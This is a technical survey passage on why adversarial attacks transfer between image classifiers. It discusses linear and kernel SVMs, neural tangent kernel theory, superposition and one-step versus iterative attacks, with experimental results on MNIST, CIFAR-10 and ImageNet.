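For wide Gaussian kernels, a shared linear part is a good reason to expect some transfer. The SVMs of Demontis and colleagues only partly fit this case, because their kernel bandwidth was about 7 and two MNIST digits are typically about 10 apart.

### Directions that the training data fix

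All linear classifiers that perfectly separate the same training data share a weak direction, which is determined by the data alone. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos proved this in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*. The direction is the weight vector w* of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. If an attacker moves any training point far enough along w*, toward the other class, every one of these classifiers will misclassify it.

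The proof is short. Standard SVM theory gives w* = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no λᵢ is negative and Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ = 0. Let w and b be the weights and constant of any other separator. It classifies every training point correctly, so yᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b) is positive for all i. Then

⟨w, w*⟩ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ + b) > 0.

Adding b changes nothing because Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ = 0. Each unit a point moves along w* toward the opposite class therefore reduces its margin by the same positive amount, and the margin eventually reaches zero.

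If w* has length 1, the training point closest to a separator's boundary reaches it after moving no more than the maximum margin in the shared direction, but other points may have to move much further. Suppose the positive points are (0, 1) and (10, 1), and the negative points are (0, −1) and (−10, −1). Then w* is (0, 1). A classifier with weights (1, 0.01) separates the data, and the point (0, 1) reaches its boundary after moving 1 unit, but the point (10, 1) has to move 1,001 units. The theorem guarantees a shared direction but doesn't limit how far points must move, so it doesn't establish that small perturbations transfer.

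Charles and colleagues extended the result to linear classifiers that make some mistakes and are trained on separate samples from the same source. With high probability, perturbing in one direction fools both classifiers on most of the training points, provided the samples are large and the weight vectors aren't too long.

Neural networks need a different argument. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no negative output weights, which assign the positive class when the output exceeds a threshold. The inputs that such a network labels negative form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The weak direction runs from any negative training point to any positive one. A convex region is an intersection of half-spaces, and the positive point must lie outside at least one of them. Moving in the weak direction leads towards the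 edge of that half-space, so any negative input moved far enough will leave the region.

The same direction works on linear classifiers, because their negative regions are half-spaces, which are also convex. The maximum-margin direction doesn't always work on the networks. Suppose the positive points are (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the negative point is (0, −1). The maximum-margin direction is straight up. A ReLU network can compute the absolute value of the first coordinate and output "positive" when that value exceeds ½. This network classifies all three points correctly, but moving the negative point upwards never changes the network's output.

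Charles and colleagues left nonlinear kernels for later work, but part of their proof still applies to them. Any kernel can be written as K(x, z) = ⟨φ(x), φ(z)⟩, where φ turns an input into a possibly infinite list of features. Replacing each x in the proof with φ(x) gives a weak direction for every machine that separates the data with that kernel. But the attacker can change only x, and there may be no change to x that moves φ(x) in that direction.

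### Fifty networks and fifty linear SVMs

The results of Charles and colleagues' MNIST experiment matched the one-way pattern in their theory. They trained 50 networks and 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 random images, and attacked 1,000 test images per model. The attack took 40 sign steps of 0.01, with budgets from 0.01 to 0.40. Adversarial examples made on the networks fooled the SVMs clearly more often than random noise did, but those made on the SVMs fooled the networks barely more often than noise.

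If networks and linear classifiers shared only a linear part, attacks crafted on linear classifiers should still have worked on the networks to some extent. Those attacks nearly failed, but the models' gradients could still have been related. The alignment between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is attacked, so the networks may have had larger margins relative to the size of their gradients.

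The SVMs may also have been poor surrogates. If they were weakly regularised, adversarial examples crafted on them would have followed quirks of the training images, as in Demontis and colleagues' digit experiment.

Charles and colleagues suggest that attacks may generally transfer more easily from complex models to simple ones. Demontis and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern, since attacks from Gaussian-kernel SVMs to networks usually worked better than the reverse.

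### Overlapping subspaces

One image usually has many weak directions, so two models could share some of them without having the same gradient. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions could fool one network and how many of those also fooled a second.

The method relies on the fact that the squared cosines between the gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If a step of the allowed length needs a cosine of at least a with the gradient to cross the boundary, then at most 1/a² perpendicular directions can work. Spacing the directions evenly around the gradient achieves this maximum, rounded down to a whole number. For example, if a fifth of the gradient's full effect is enough to fool the model, a is 1/5 and there are 25 such directions.

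On MNIST, with changes of Euclidean length up to 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions per image that fooled a fully connected network, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper one. Random combinations of the successful directions, scaled to length 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the deeper one 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found about 15 directions, of which only about 2 transferred.

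The size of the adversarial subspaces can't be the main reason they intersect here, although Tramèr and colleagues reason that larger subspaces are more likely to do so. Two random 44-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space almost never share a direction, because 44 + 44 is far less than 784. The networks must have had related gradients for some other reason. The method also builds every direction around the surrogate's gradient, so the number of directions it finds mostly reflects how large that gradient is compared with the margin.

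They also measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different models lie. For logistic regression, SVMs and networks, they moved each image in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, or a random input, and recorded where each model's prediction changed. In most cases, the image was farther from the surrogate's boundary than the two models' boundaries were from each other. When both models were networks, a line towards an adversarial example crossed the surrogate's boundary after 1.64 units on average, and the gap to the target's boundary averaged 0.32, or 0.63 if the target had been adversarially trained. In either case, an attack of length 5 would usually cross both boundaries.

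This explains why attacks that overshoot the surrogate's boundary tend to transfer better than attacks that stay close to it. Tramèr and colleagues tried a method that searches only the region around the image where the network is exactly linear. Its examples transferred 17% of the time, compared with about 95% for a single gradient step. The SVMs were an exception, since the gaps were much larger when one of them was the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to training a separate classifier for each digit.

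### The line between the class averages

The simplest weak direction needs no model at all. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the images in each class and moved every image along the line between the averages, towards the other class. They tested this on 3s and 7s, with a movement of length 4:

| Model | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
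| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The quadratic model is a kernel machine with a polynomial kernel of degree 2, so this is direct evidence that a nonlinear kernel machine and neural networks share a weak direction. Tramèr and colleagues also tried a sign version on all ten digits, moving each pixel by 0.3 according to the sign of the difference between two class averages. Accuracy fell to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network, with the other models in between. This is in effect a one-step sign attack without a surrogate, although 0.3 is a large perturbation.

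The theory covers any model whose score is a linear function of fixed features φ(x), which includes every kernel machine. Its two main conditions are that the model's weights point roughly along the difference between the class averages of the features, and that moving the input between the class averages of the inputs moves the features in about the same direction. If both hold, the shifted inputs fool the model with non-zero probability. The proof underestimates the sideways movement of the features, using 1 − Δ where the geometry requires √(1 − Δ²), with Δ the cosine between the weights and the difference in feature averages. The requirement should therefore be stricter than the published one. The conclusion is also weak, since a non-zero probability could be very small, and the measured accuracies are better evidence.

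With a Gaussian kernel, the difference between the class averages of the features scores an input by its average similarity to one class minus its average similarity to the other. This is a kernel machine with equal weights within each class, and the weights sum to zero. By the wide-bandwidth formula, its gradient tends to point along the line between the class averages of the inputs themselves. With a narrow kernel, only a few nearby training images affect the gradient, so it can point in a different direction.

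Transfer can fail even when both models are accurate and easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering two central pixels in each image. The two pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so their product identified the digit perfectly, but neither pixel was informative by itself. A linear model can't use a product, so it still relied on the shape of the digit, while the quadratic model used the pixels.

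Before the alteration, more than 60% of attacks of length 4 transferred between the two models. Afterwards, ordinary gradient attacks still fooled the linear model, and flipping the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack transferred. The gradient of a product x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), so its sign varies from image to image and no fixed weight vector can match it. The dataset is artificial, but it rules out any general law that accurate, vulnerable models must share their weaknesses. It also shows that a kernel machine can depend on a feature that a linear classifier trained on the same images cannot detect.

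### Faint patterns that predict the label

Besides the visible differences between class averages, networks may use patterns that people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that datasets contain many faint patterns that predict the label, and that attacks work by altering them. They call a feature non-robust if it is useful on ordinary images but a small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong label. Models that learn from the same kind of data would tend to use the same non-robust features, so an attack on one would affect the others.

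For example, suppose one feature averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. A second feature averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both are Gaussian and independent, each predicts the class correctly 84% of the time. The best linear classifier gives them weights in the ratio 1 to 10, because the second feature is ten times smaller. With weights of 1 and 10, a typical positive input, (1, 0.1), has a score of 2. Lowering both features by 0.2 reduces the score by 2.2, of which 2 comes from the second feature, and flips the predicted class.

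A classifier that followed the class averages would use weights of 1 and 0.1. Its gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with the first classifier's, but the signs match, so FGSM makes the same change to the input on either model. In this example the direction of the one-step sign attack transfers perfectly, but the attack doesn't flip the class. It lowers the second classifier's score only from 1.01 to 0.79 because that classifier gives the faint feature so little weight.

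To test their account, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly all the labels look wrong. They altered each CIFAR-10 image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", with only the faint perturbation linking it to that class. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

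With new labels chosen at random, the new networks were 63.3% accurate. In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently predicted the wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%, compared with 10% expected from guessing and 95.3% from normal training. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class of ordinary images.

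Ilyas and colleagues linked this to transfer by training five network architectures on the stricter dataset, which they had made with a ResNet-50. When the same architectures were trained normally, ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the ones that had learned most from the stricter dataset. Their account predicts this, but they tested only five architectures, none of them a kernel machine. Architectures that resemble ResNet-50 might also score high on both measures for other reasons.

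Not every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who designed perturbations not to transfer and found that networks could not learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. This distinction supports Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer, even if that explanation doesn't cover every successful attack.

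### Are they real features?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that a pattern may help a network predict labels without being informative in any broader sense. They made datasets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. On these they trained some models with labels in the ordinary way, and others without labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each model had learned.

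Each accuracy was divided by the accuracy of a model trained the same way on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134.

Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between three different architectures that had all learned from labels, but poorly between models that had learned in different ways, even when they shared an architecture. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a way of learning.

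This narrows Ilyas and colleagues' claim more than it refutes it. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and a pattern can do that even if encoding it doesn't help a model fill in missing patches. The important result for transfer is that the training task mattered more than the architecture, although all the supervised architectures were convolutional networks.

An ordinary kernel machine doesn't fit neatly into either group. It learns its weights from the labels, as a supervised network does, but its features come from a fixed formula that doesn't depend on the labels. In that respect it resembles a linear classifier on top of a model trained without labels. Li and colleagues' results therefore don't settle whether a network's shortcuts should work on it.

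### Features in superposition

A newer explanation is based on superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more features than they have internal dimensions. The directions representing different features can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates others. An attacker can make small changes to many unrelated features so that the side effects add up to a wrong answer.

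Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks where they could control it exactly. Each input contained separate pieces of evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. The network had to represent the evidence in fewer dimensions than there were classes, so the directions for different classes overlapped. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those predicted from the overlaps. When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

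Transfer depended on whether networks with different random starting weights arranged their features in the same way. When the pieces of evidence were independent, the arrangements varied and 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence came in correlated pairs, 33% did. When the evidence followed a pattern of correlation across all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. The data therefore caused the shared weakness here too, but by influencing how the networks arranged their features internally.

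The evidence from real images is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow final layer and used that layer's weights to predict how an attack should affect the classes not involved in it. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

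Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In their small models, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They list transfer among the facts superposition could explain. In a full-sized image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it.

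### What a fixed kernel can share

A standard Gaussian-kernel machine has no narrow internal layer. Its features φ(x) occupy an infinite-dimensional space, so nothing forces them to overlap as they do in superposition. If a network's weak directions came mainly from accidental overlaps in its own layers, attacks on it should have little effect on a kernel machine. Demontis and colleagues found the opposite when the task was to distinguish 8s from 9s. But their networks had only two classes to separate, so they may have needed little superposition.

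The faint-feature account allows for transfer to a fixed kernel but doesn't guarantee it. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function of the input, so a machine can use one without having learned how to construct it. But the kernel limits which patterns have much influence. A Gaussian kernel compares whole images by distance, and a faint pattern adds little to that distance. The machine can compensate with large weights, but regularisation discourages them. Kernel machines that adjust their own features, such as recursive feature machines, can more freely amplify such patterns.

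The positions of the classes give the clearest prediction of when models will share weak directions. If the classes separate reasonably well along the line between their averages and the kernel is wide, a fixed-kernel machine will have a gradient roughly along that line. A network that has learned the same broad difference will be weak in the same direction. The prediction fails for narrow kernels and for tasks like the one with the two altered pixels, where the averages don't show what distinguishes the classes. It fits the strong transfer on 8s and 9s, a simple task on which even linear classifiers do well. It gives less reason to expect a network's attack to work on a fixed kernel for photographs, on which linear classifiers do much worse.

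## What does it explain that very wide networks behave like kernel machines?

A very wide neural network, trained in small steps, computes almost the same function as a kernel machine whose kernel comes from the network's architecture. Attacks on that kernel machine should therefore fool the network, and they do in experiments with wide two-layer networks. But a practical network's kernel changes during training, and attacks computed from the initial kernel then stop working. The argument also doesn't apply to a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel chosen independently of the network.

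### From a network to its kernel

Let p be the list of all a network's parameters and p₀ their random starting values. If training moves the parameters only a little, the output for an input x is approximately

f(x; p) ≈ f(x; p₀) + ⟨∇ₚf(x; p₀), p − p₀⟩.

This is linear in the parameters, though not in x. It amounts to a linear model on a fixed set of features, the entries of the parameter gradient ∇ₚf(x; p₀). The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of these features at two inputs:

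Θ(x, z) = ⟨∇ₚf(x; p₀), ∇ₚf(z; p₀)⟩.

The kernel also determines what a training step does. With the square loss (halved for convenience) and a step size of η, one step changes the output at any input x by about

−η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

If the output at the training example xᵢ is too low, a gradient descent step raises the output at all inputs that are similar to xᵢ under the kernel Θ. Each step adds a multiple of Θ(x, xᵢ) to the output at x for every training example xᵢ. As long as the kernel stays the same, the total change over training is Σᵢ αᵢΘ(x, xᵢ), which is the score of a kernel machine.

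The kernel is easy to work out for the two-layer network that Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) used in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* The network has m ReLU neurons and computes (1/√m) Σₗ aₗ max(0, ⟨wₗ, x⟩), and training changes only the weight vectors wₗ. The gradient with respect to wₗ is aₗx/√m if the neuron is active for x, and zero if it isn't. Each aₗ is +1 or −1, so

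Θ(x, z) = ⟨x, z⟩ × (the share of neurons active for both x and z).

With random Gaussian weights, this share approaches 1/2 − φ/2π as the network gets wider, where φ is the angle between x and z. The limit is 1/2 for inputs that point the same way, 1/4 for perpendicular inputs and 0 for opposite ones. In a network with 10,000 neurons, the share is typically within 0.005 of the limit.

Training could change the kernel by switching neurons on or off, but a wide network can learn while switching only a small fraction of them. Suppose the weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian, x has length 1 and the output has to change by 1. About half the neurons are active, and if they contribute equally to the change, each must shift its input ⟨wₗ, x⟩ by 2/√m. With 10,000 neurons the shift is 0.02, which switches off about 0.4% of all neurons. With 100 neurons the shift is 0.2, which switches off about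 4%. Researchers call training that barely changes the kernel "lazy".

For the square loss and very small steps, the kernel machine after t steps has an exact formula:

fₜ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−ηtΘ(X, X))) Y.

Here X is the set of training inputs, Y is their labels, and Θ(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values between every pair of training inputs. As t grows, the exponential goes to zero and the machine fits every training label exactly.

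*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (Hou, Peng and Yang, 2026) bounds the gap between the output of a sufficiently wide network and this formula. With high probability, the gap is at most a constant times m^(−1/12)·√(ln m) for every input in a bounded region and at every stage of training, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. If the gap is at most κ, any attack that pushes the kernel machine's score past zero by more than κ must also fool the network, whether or not the two models' input gradients agree. The bound shrinks very slowly as width grows, although the true gap may shrink faster. Starting from a width of 10,000, halving the bound takes a network about a million times wider.

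The formula leaves out the network's random starting function, f(x; p₀), which lazy training never fully removes. Hou and colleagues cancel it by starting with two identical copies of the network and subtracting one from the other. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) shows that, without such a correction, a badly scaled starting function can make lazily trained networks less robust. The starting function differs from one network to the next, so an attack based only on the kernel can't exploit the weakness this function creates.

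Bubeck and colleagues proved that random networks are vulnerable to one-step attacks, and lazy training doesn't remove this weakness. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves that a single gradient step still fools lazily trained networks, even those guaranteed to perform well on new data.

### Attacking a network without training one

Tsilivis and Kempe used the kernel to attack networks they hadn't examined. The attacker needs the target's architecture, training images and labels. From these, the attacker computes Θ(X, X) and solves for the weights αᵢ. With two classes, the adversarial example is

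x' = x − yε · sign(Σᵢ αᵢ∇ₓΘ(x, xᵢ)).

This is FGSM applied to the kernel machine with the cross-entropy loss.

The attack is called "training-free" because it requires no surrogate network, but it still takes a lot of computation. For 50,000 MNIST images, Θ(X, X) has 2.5 billion entries, or about 10 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and the attacker has to solve a linear system with this matrix.

Tsilivis and Kempe tested the attack on two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 neurons. One task was to classify all ten MNIST digits, with a budget of 0.3. The other was to separate cars from planes in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each and a budget of 8/255. They trained three networks for each dataset with different random starting weights, using the square loss and a small fixed step size, for 100,000 passes through the data. At several points in training they compared each network's input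 gradient with the kernel machine's, after subtracting the network's initial output. They aligned the two time scales by hand at pass 1,000 and assumed they were proportional from there.

The gradients agreed closely throughout. Tsilivis and Kempe plot the cosines for cars and planes on a scale from 0.86 to 0.96, and those for MNIST on a scale from 0.70 to 1.00. By comparison, Demontis and colleagues' digit experiment found alignments between 0.57 and 0.79 for networks and Gaussian-kernel SVMs. In the earlier Gaussian illustration, a cosine of 0.9 means a transferred one-step attack keeps 90% of its white-box effect.

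The kernel's adversarial examples lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as FGSM examples computed on the networks themselves. For cars and planes, accuracy under both attacks was above 0% early in training but fell to 0% by the end. On MNIST, accuracy under both attacks was low enough to plot on a scale from 0% to 2%.

The equal success rates are less informative than the cosines between the gradients. When both attacks fool a network on every image, their success rates can't show whether one is stronger, and an MNIST budget of 0.3 is large enough for a much weaker attack to succeed. Tsilivis and Kempe also didn't compare the attacks with random noise. The similarity of the gradients is harder to dismiss because noise or general damage to the images wouldn't produce it.

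The attacker in this experiment also knew the targets' training images and trained the kernel machine on exactly the same ones, whereas Demontis and colleagues trained surrogates and targets on different images. Sharing training data removes one of the main reasons for two models' gradients to differ, so the result shows how well transfer can work under very favourable conditions.

Networks with different random starting weights all had gradients close to the kernel machine's, and so close to each other's. This explains why attacks transfer between wide networks of the same design. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that the explanation might extend to networks of different depths, because when a layer is added to a fully connected network, the new kernel is a fairly simple function of the old one. They didn't test this, and they say that the transfer results need further study across architectures,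 kernels and datasets.

### What the kernel's eigenvectors show

The kernel also gives a precise version of the robust and non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues proposed. The matrix Θ(X, X) has eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, one of each for every training image. They split the fully trained kernel machine into a sum of functions,

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λᵢ) · Θ(x, X)vᵢ · ⟨vᵢ, Y⟩.

Each function gives an image a score, so it can act as a classifier by itself. Tsilivis and Kempe treated each function as a feature and measured its usefulness by its accuracy on held-out images and its robustness by its accuracy on FGSM examples made against that feature alone.

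The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be the most robust. The network learns these first, because after t steps the machine has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt) of feature i. When ηt is 0.03, it has learned 95% of a feature with an eigenvalue of 100 but only 3% of one with an eigenvalue of 1. A network trained for longer therefore relies more on less robust features. This is consistent with the car–plane networks becoming less accurate under attack as they trained.

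Some of the top features were recognisable. For one CIFAR-10 image, the fourth feature seemed to capture the main colour and the fifth the horizontal edges. Many others were useful but had almost no robustness, and they looked like noise to a person. Two features ranked beyond 8,000th out of 10,000 were still 67.9% and 72.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether discarding non-robust features would protect a kernel machine from attack. They ranked the features by robustness and built machines from only the most robust ones. This gave some protection when the task was to distinguish cars from planes. For the ten digits, no selection of features was both accurate and robust. On MNIST, one-step and ten-step attacks made on the full kernel machine were about equally effective against the reduced machines.

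The features were fairly consistent across seven kernels, five from fully connected networks and two from convolutional ones. This suggests that the data largely determine the features, but it is limited evidence for transfer. Attacks mainly exploit non-robust features, and the side-by-side images cover only the first five features, which are mostly robust. Tsilivis and Kempe also show that the kernels have similar distributions of usefulness and robustness over their first 100 features, but two kernels could match in this way and still have non-robust features that point in different directions.

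### When the kernel changes during training

Practical networks are usually much narrower relative to their depth than the theory requires, and they train with larger steps. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tracked the kernel of ResNet18 over 100 epochs (passes through the data) of training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They calculated the kernel on 500 training images.

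The kernel changed quickly at first and was close to its final form within about 30 epochs. Adversarial training quickly led to a different kernel. When Loo and colleagues switched from ordinary to adversarial training halfway through, the kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start.

They then tested how well each kernel worked by itself. They froze it, discarded what the network had already learned to output, and trained a new classifier on the frozen kernel, with either ordinary or adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a PGD budget of 4/255:

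| Frozen kernel | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, PGD | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 34.1% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| After ordinary training | 85.1% | 41.4% | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| After adversarial training | 79.7% | 55.5% | 81.2% | 57.5% |

A normal adversarially trained ResNet18 was 81.6% accurate on unaltered images and 51.8% accurate under PGD.

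These transfer results differ sharply from those of Tsilivis and Kempe. Loo and colleagues made PGD examples on classifiers built from the kernel at each stage and tested them on the fully trained network. Examples made with the initial kernel did not transfer at all, although they reduced the surrogate's own accuracy to zero. The surrogate was only 34.1% accurate before the attack, so it had learned little of what the final network learned. The initial kernel also came from a single network of ordinary width, so it contained random variation that averages out in a very wide one.

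With ordinary training, attacks transferred much better the later the surrogate's kernel was taken within the first 15 epochs, and then slowly worse with kernels taken after that. Loo and colleagues infer that the final network's weaknesses come mainly from features it learned early. Even at their best, these attacks were far less effective than attacks computed from the network itself. Attacks were about as effective as the network's own when the surrogate kept the network's existing output and used the frozen kernel only for further training. Much of that surrogate's effectiveness therefore comes from the network's output rather than the kernel.

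Gradient masking could explain part of this pattern. A network with ordinary training has almost no accuracy under PGD, yet a new classifier on its frozen kernel reached 41.4%, with an uncertainty of nearly 10 points. Loo and colleagues note that PGD was designed to attack ordinary networks and may not be reliable against classifiers with frozen kernels. If PGD finds poor adversarial examples on such a classifier, those examples will also transfer badly. This concern doesn't apply to the result for the initial kernel.

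Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked how the kernel changes during training, in a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It changed more under adversarial training than under ordinary training, but settled sooner. The 20 largest eigenvalues also accounted for a larger share of the kernel, which Tsilivis and Kempe interpret as greater reliance on robust features. Loo and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training spread the kernel over more eigenvectors. Both measures can rise together because one gives much more weight to the largest eigenvalues, but it isn't clear that adversarial training concentrates the kernel in general. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) reports that the kernel can keep changing after the early stage of adversarial training.

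### Early stopping and fitted noise

If a wide network and its kernel machine are nearly the same function, a proof that one is robust or vulnerable largely applies to the other. Hou and colleagues studied how robustness depends on when training stops. They consider regression, where the model predicts a number, and let the attacker move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to r. The adversarial risk is the average squared error at the worst point the attacker can reach.

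Suppose there are n noisy training examples with d inputs each, and the true function has smoothness s, roughly the number of derivatives it has. For two or more inputs and s above d/2, the lowest risk that any method can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

r² + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The first term reflects how much the true function can vary across the changes an attacker can make to an input, so more data can't reduce it. The second is the error from having limited data. With five input variables and a smoothness of 3, a hundred times more data makes the second term about twelve times smaller.

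A sufficiently wide network achieves this optimal rate with ordinary training if training stops at time n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), in the theory's units. If training continues until the network fits every label, the network approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the function with the least complexity, as measured by the kernel, that passes through all the training points. Hou and colleagues proved that this interpolant's adversarial risk is at least a constant times log(nrᵈ), provided nrᵈ grows without limit.

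The interpolant reproduces the noise in every label, and an attacker can move the input to whichever training point within reach has the worst noise. The number of points within reach, k, grows like nrᵈ. The largest of k Gaussian errors is roughly √(2 ln k) standard deviations, so the worst squared error grows like ln k. Going from 100 points within reach to 10,000 therefore only doubles the bound.

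This can happen before training fully converges. With 1,000 examples, five inputs and a smoothness of 3, the optimal stopping time is about 43, and the lower bound applies after about 4 million, ignoring constants. The theorems don't cover the times in between. In experiments with the exact kernel on two artificial datasets and one of diabetes patients, risk fell and then rose as training continued. The rise was steep with one input but levelled off in the other cases. A network with 100,000 neurons, trained on ten noisy points, also developed sharp spikes at those points.

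A kernel machine can have low error on ordinary inputs and still be vulnerable to adversarial ones. Hou and colleagues added a very narrow Laplacian kernel to the NTK, which lets the machine use tiny spikes to fit the noise. Its ordinary error goes to zero as the amount of data grows, but its adversarial risk still diverges. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, had already extended a similar argument to two-layer NTK networks. Hou and colleagues object that its assumptions effectively reduce the NTK to a linear model.

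These results are hard to apply to images. For MNIST, the condition on s would require a true function with more than 392 derivatives. The attacker must also be able to reach other training points, but two digits are typically about 10 apart in Euclidean distance, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows a change of at most 2.8. Fitted noise may therefore contribute little to ordinary attacks on digits. Where it does contribute, it should help attacks transfer between models trained on the same noisy labels, but not between models trained on separate data.

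### Kernels that don't come from the network

A Gaussian kernel treats distant inputs as unrelated, but the two-layer NTK has no bandwidth, and doubling an input's length doubles the machine's score. Lazy training gives no reason to expect similar input gradients from machines with such different kernels. Neither Tsilivis and Kempe nor Loo and colleagues tested attacks on a Gaussian or Laplacian kernel machine.

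The NTK is closer to the Laplacian kernel than to the Gaussian kernel. Hou and colleagues show that the NTK of a deep ReLU network can represent the same functions as a standard space with smoothness (d + 1)/2, and a Laplacian kernel based on Euclidean distance generates that same space. The Gaussian kernel generates a much smaller space that contains only infinitely smooth functions. However, two kernels that represent the same functions can still produce different fits to the same training set, because their measures of complexity agree only up to constant factors, which can be large when there are many inputs.

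The NTK can't account for the strong transfer between networks and Gaussian-kernel SVMs in Demontis and colleagues' digit experiment, because those networks had only 50 neurons per layer and the SVMs used a kernel unrelated to the networks. The models did share a simple task and training images from the same source.

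## Do one-step attacks carry over better than iterative ones?

One-step attacks often transfer better than iterative attacks of ten or twenty steps, but iterative attacks with more steps can overtake them. FGSM has an advantage partly because it moves almost every pixel by the full budget, while a short iterative attack changes many pixels by much less. Newer iterative attacks, which average or smooth the surrogate's gradients, transfer much better than FGSM. Nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks between neural networks.

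### The first comparison on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested transfer on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They altered 1,000 photographs and tested transfer between four convolutional networks, three versions of Inception v3 and one Inception v4. Each pixel value could change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They compared FGSM with I-FGSM, which took 20 steps of size 1, and with another 20-step attack that pushed the image towards the class to which the surrogate assigned the lowest probability.

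The table gives the range of results across the networks. A top-5 error means the correct class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

| Attack | Error rate on the surrogate | Transfer rate of successful examples | Error rate on targets, all examples | Top-5 error rate on targets, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70% | 47–59% | 45–55% | 22–30% |
| I-FGSM | 73–79% | 30–46% | 40–51% | 13–19% |
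| Iterative, least likely class | 99–100% | 9–15% | 27–35% | 9–13% |

Attacks that worked better on the surrogate transferred worse. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks were the best choice against an unknown model. They suggested that iterative attacks might overfit to the surrogate's parameters but did not test this.

The transfer rate exaggerates FGSM's lead because it covers only examples that fooled the surrogate. FGSM fooled the surrogate on fewer images, probably the ones closest to a decision boundary, which other networks would also tend to misclassify. Averaged over all pairs of networks, FGSM led I-FGSM by about 15 percentage points on this measure but by only about 5 when all examples were included. The networks also misclassified about 22% of unaltered photographs. FGSM's lead in top-5 errors is more convincing, since FGSM raised the top-5 error rate by about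 20 points from a baseline of 6%, roughly twice as much as I-FGSM did.

### Overfitting to the surrogate's curvature

After the first step, the direction of an iterative attack depends on how the surrogate's loss curves. If that curvature is peculiar to the surrogate, those steps may do little to the target. For a small change δ, the surrogate's loss rises by about

⟨g, δ⟩ + ½ δᵀHδ,

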